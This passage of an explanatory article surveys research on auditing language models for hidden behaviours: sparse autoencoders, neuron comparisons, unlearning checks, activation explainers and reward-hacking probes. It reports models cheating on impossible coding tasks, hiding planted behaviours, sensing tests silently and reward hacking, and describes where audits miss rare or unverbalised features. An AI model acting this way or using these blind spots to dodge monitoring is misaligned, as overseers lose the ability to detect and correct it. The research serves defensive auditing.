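The three best tools use another model to create a wide variety of inputs, which makes it more likely that one will bring out the behaviour. None of the three examines the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. The autoencoder tool read activations from 50 generic prompts, so it could show a feature only if one of those prompts activated it. If a feature is active on 1% of such prompts, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 will activate it.

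The autoencoder did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, where latents related to regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask the right questions. But with two of the tools that vary the inputs, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

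In another model, which cheated on impossible programming tasks, the autoencoder found latents for the format of programming competitions. These were closely related to the cheating, but the agent responded by asking general questions about coding and didn't discover it. An audit can therefore find a relevant feature and still miss the behaviour. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent might have used the same latents better.

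Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Using neurons to find hidden behaviour

An auditor with a copy of the model from before finetuning can compare it with the finetuned model. Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron in their second study, published in November 2026. They examined models with backdoors, models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up preferences from apparently unrelated data. They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and used them to build auditing methods that use the model's weights.

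This doesn't depend on the trigger appearing in the auditor's text, because finetuning changes the weights either way. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons can help explain the change. However, the method needs an earlier copy of the model for comparison, and there may be no suitable copy if the behaviour developed during the original training.

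They also tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each one most, its automated description and its effect on the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes them useful when no labels exist, although someone still has to name the concept.

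The same study also examined models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives the main results. On 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the training to forget.

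Most of the forgetting methods therefore seem to have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. An auditor relying on the multiple-choice scores would have concluded that it was gone. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who retrained such models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which the models couldn't have inferred from the retrained ones, returned to 88% of its original level.

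In this case the researchers knew which knowledge to look for and had 1,987 questions to test for it. A rare concept that nobody has thought of would have no such test.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Interpretability tools have also found behaviours that nobody deliberately trained into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes a tool made from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately.

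Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions showed that the model's activations indicated it was in a test, although its answer didn't mention this. Other methods supported the finding. In a separate benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

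Unlike a probe, the tool doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but its training penalises it little for omitting faint features. A feature at strength 0.3 alongside 50 features at strength 1 accounts for only about 0.2% of the vector's squared length, so leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction. The tool also can't find a feature that is inactive in all the activations researchers give it.

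Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports another internal signal, this one for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking in real time. But reward hacking has become common enough to supply examples for training a probe, so this success gives only limited evidence about whether probes could detect behaviours that have occurred once or never.

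Developers increasingly need tools of this kind, because auditors depend more on a model's activations when less of its reasoning appears in its text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that tests found the model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

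Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. It now focuses on work that could help with safety soon, such as monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't express in words and tracing the causes of incidents. An investigation after an incident starts with at least one example, so it is much easier than looking for a feature that has never caused a visible problem.

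### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Planted behaviours may be much easier to find than rare features that develop naturally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms, which are models finetuned to have a planted behaviour, with the original models. They ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. These differences often revealed the subject of the finetuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, they corresponded to words such as "culinary".

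An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

This trace differs from a rare feature because it is present even in text unrelated to the planted behaviour. Averaging 10,000 readings would reduce crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.11 to about 0.001, so even a constant shift of 0.01 would be obvious. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens would probably not appear in the sample at all. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples, and the traces mostly disappeared when the training data were more varied. Models learn natural behaviours from data that are far more varied still.

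How well a tool detects a planted behaviour can depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al., 2026) compared models that showed the same planted behaviour equally strongly but had been trained in different ways. It tested activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles' success varied greatly with the training method, and the pattern didn't carry over consistently to other behaviours, tools or models. A good result on one set of models with planted behaviours may therefore be weak evidence of how a tool will perform on another.

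*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check both that a planted behaviour appears when it should and that the model's general abilities remain intact. It also reviews earlier work and finds that studies seldom measured whether the activations remained natural. Without that check, a tool might succeed by detecting a side effect of the training.

In some ways the planted behaviours are harder to find than naturally rare flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit to them, whereas a model with a naturally rare flaw might reveal it as soon as somebody asked the right question. But the auditors in these studies know there is something to find, while an auditor of a new model has no such assurance.

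The largest known difference is frequency. In AuditBench, half of the 6,000 conversations used for one kind of training demonstrated the planted behaviour, and many of the behaviours affect a large share of the model's answers. If a trigger occurs once in ten million tokens, and conversations average 1,000 tokens, one conversation in 10,000 contains it. The trigger would probably not appear in any of 6,000 conversations.
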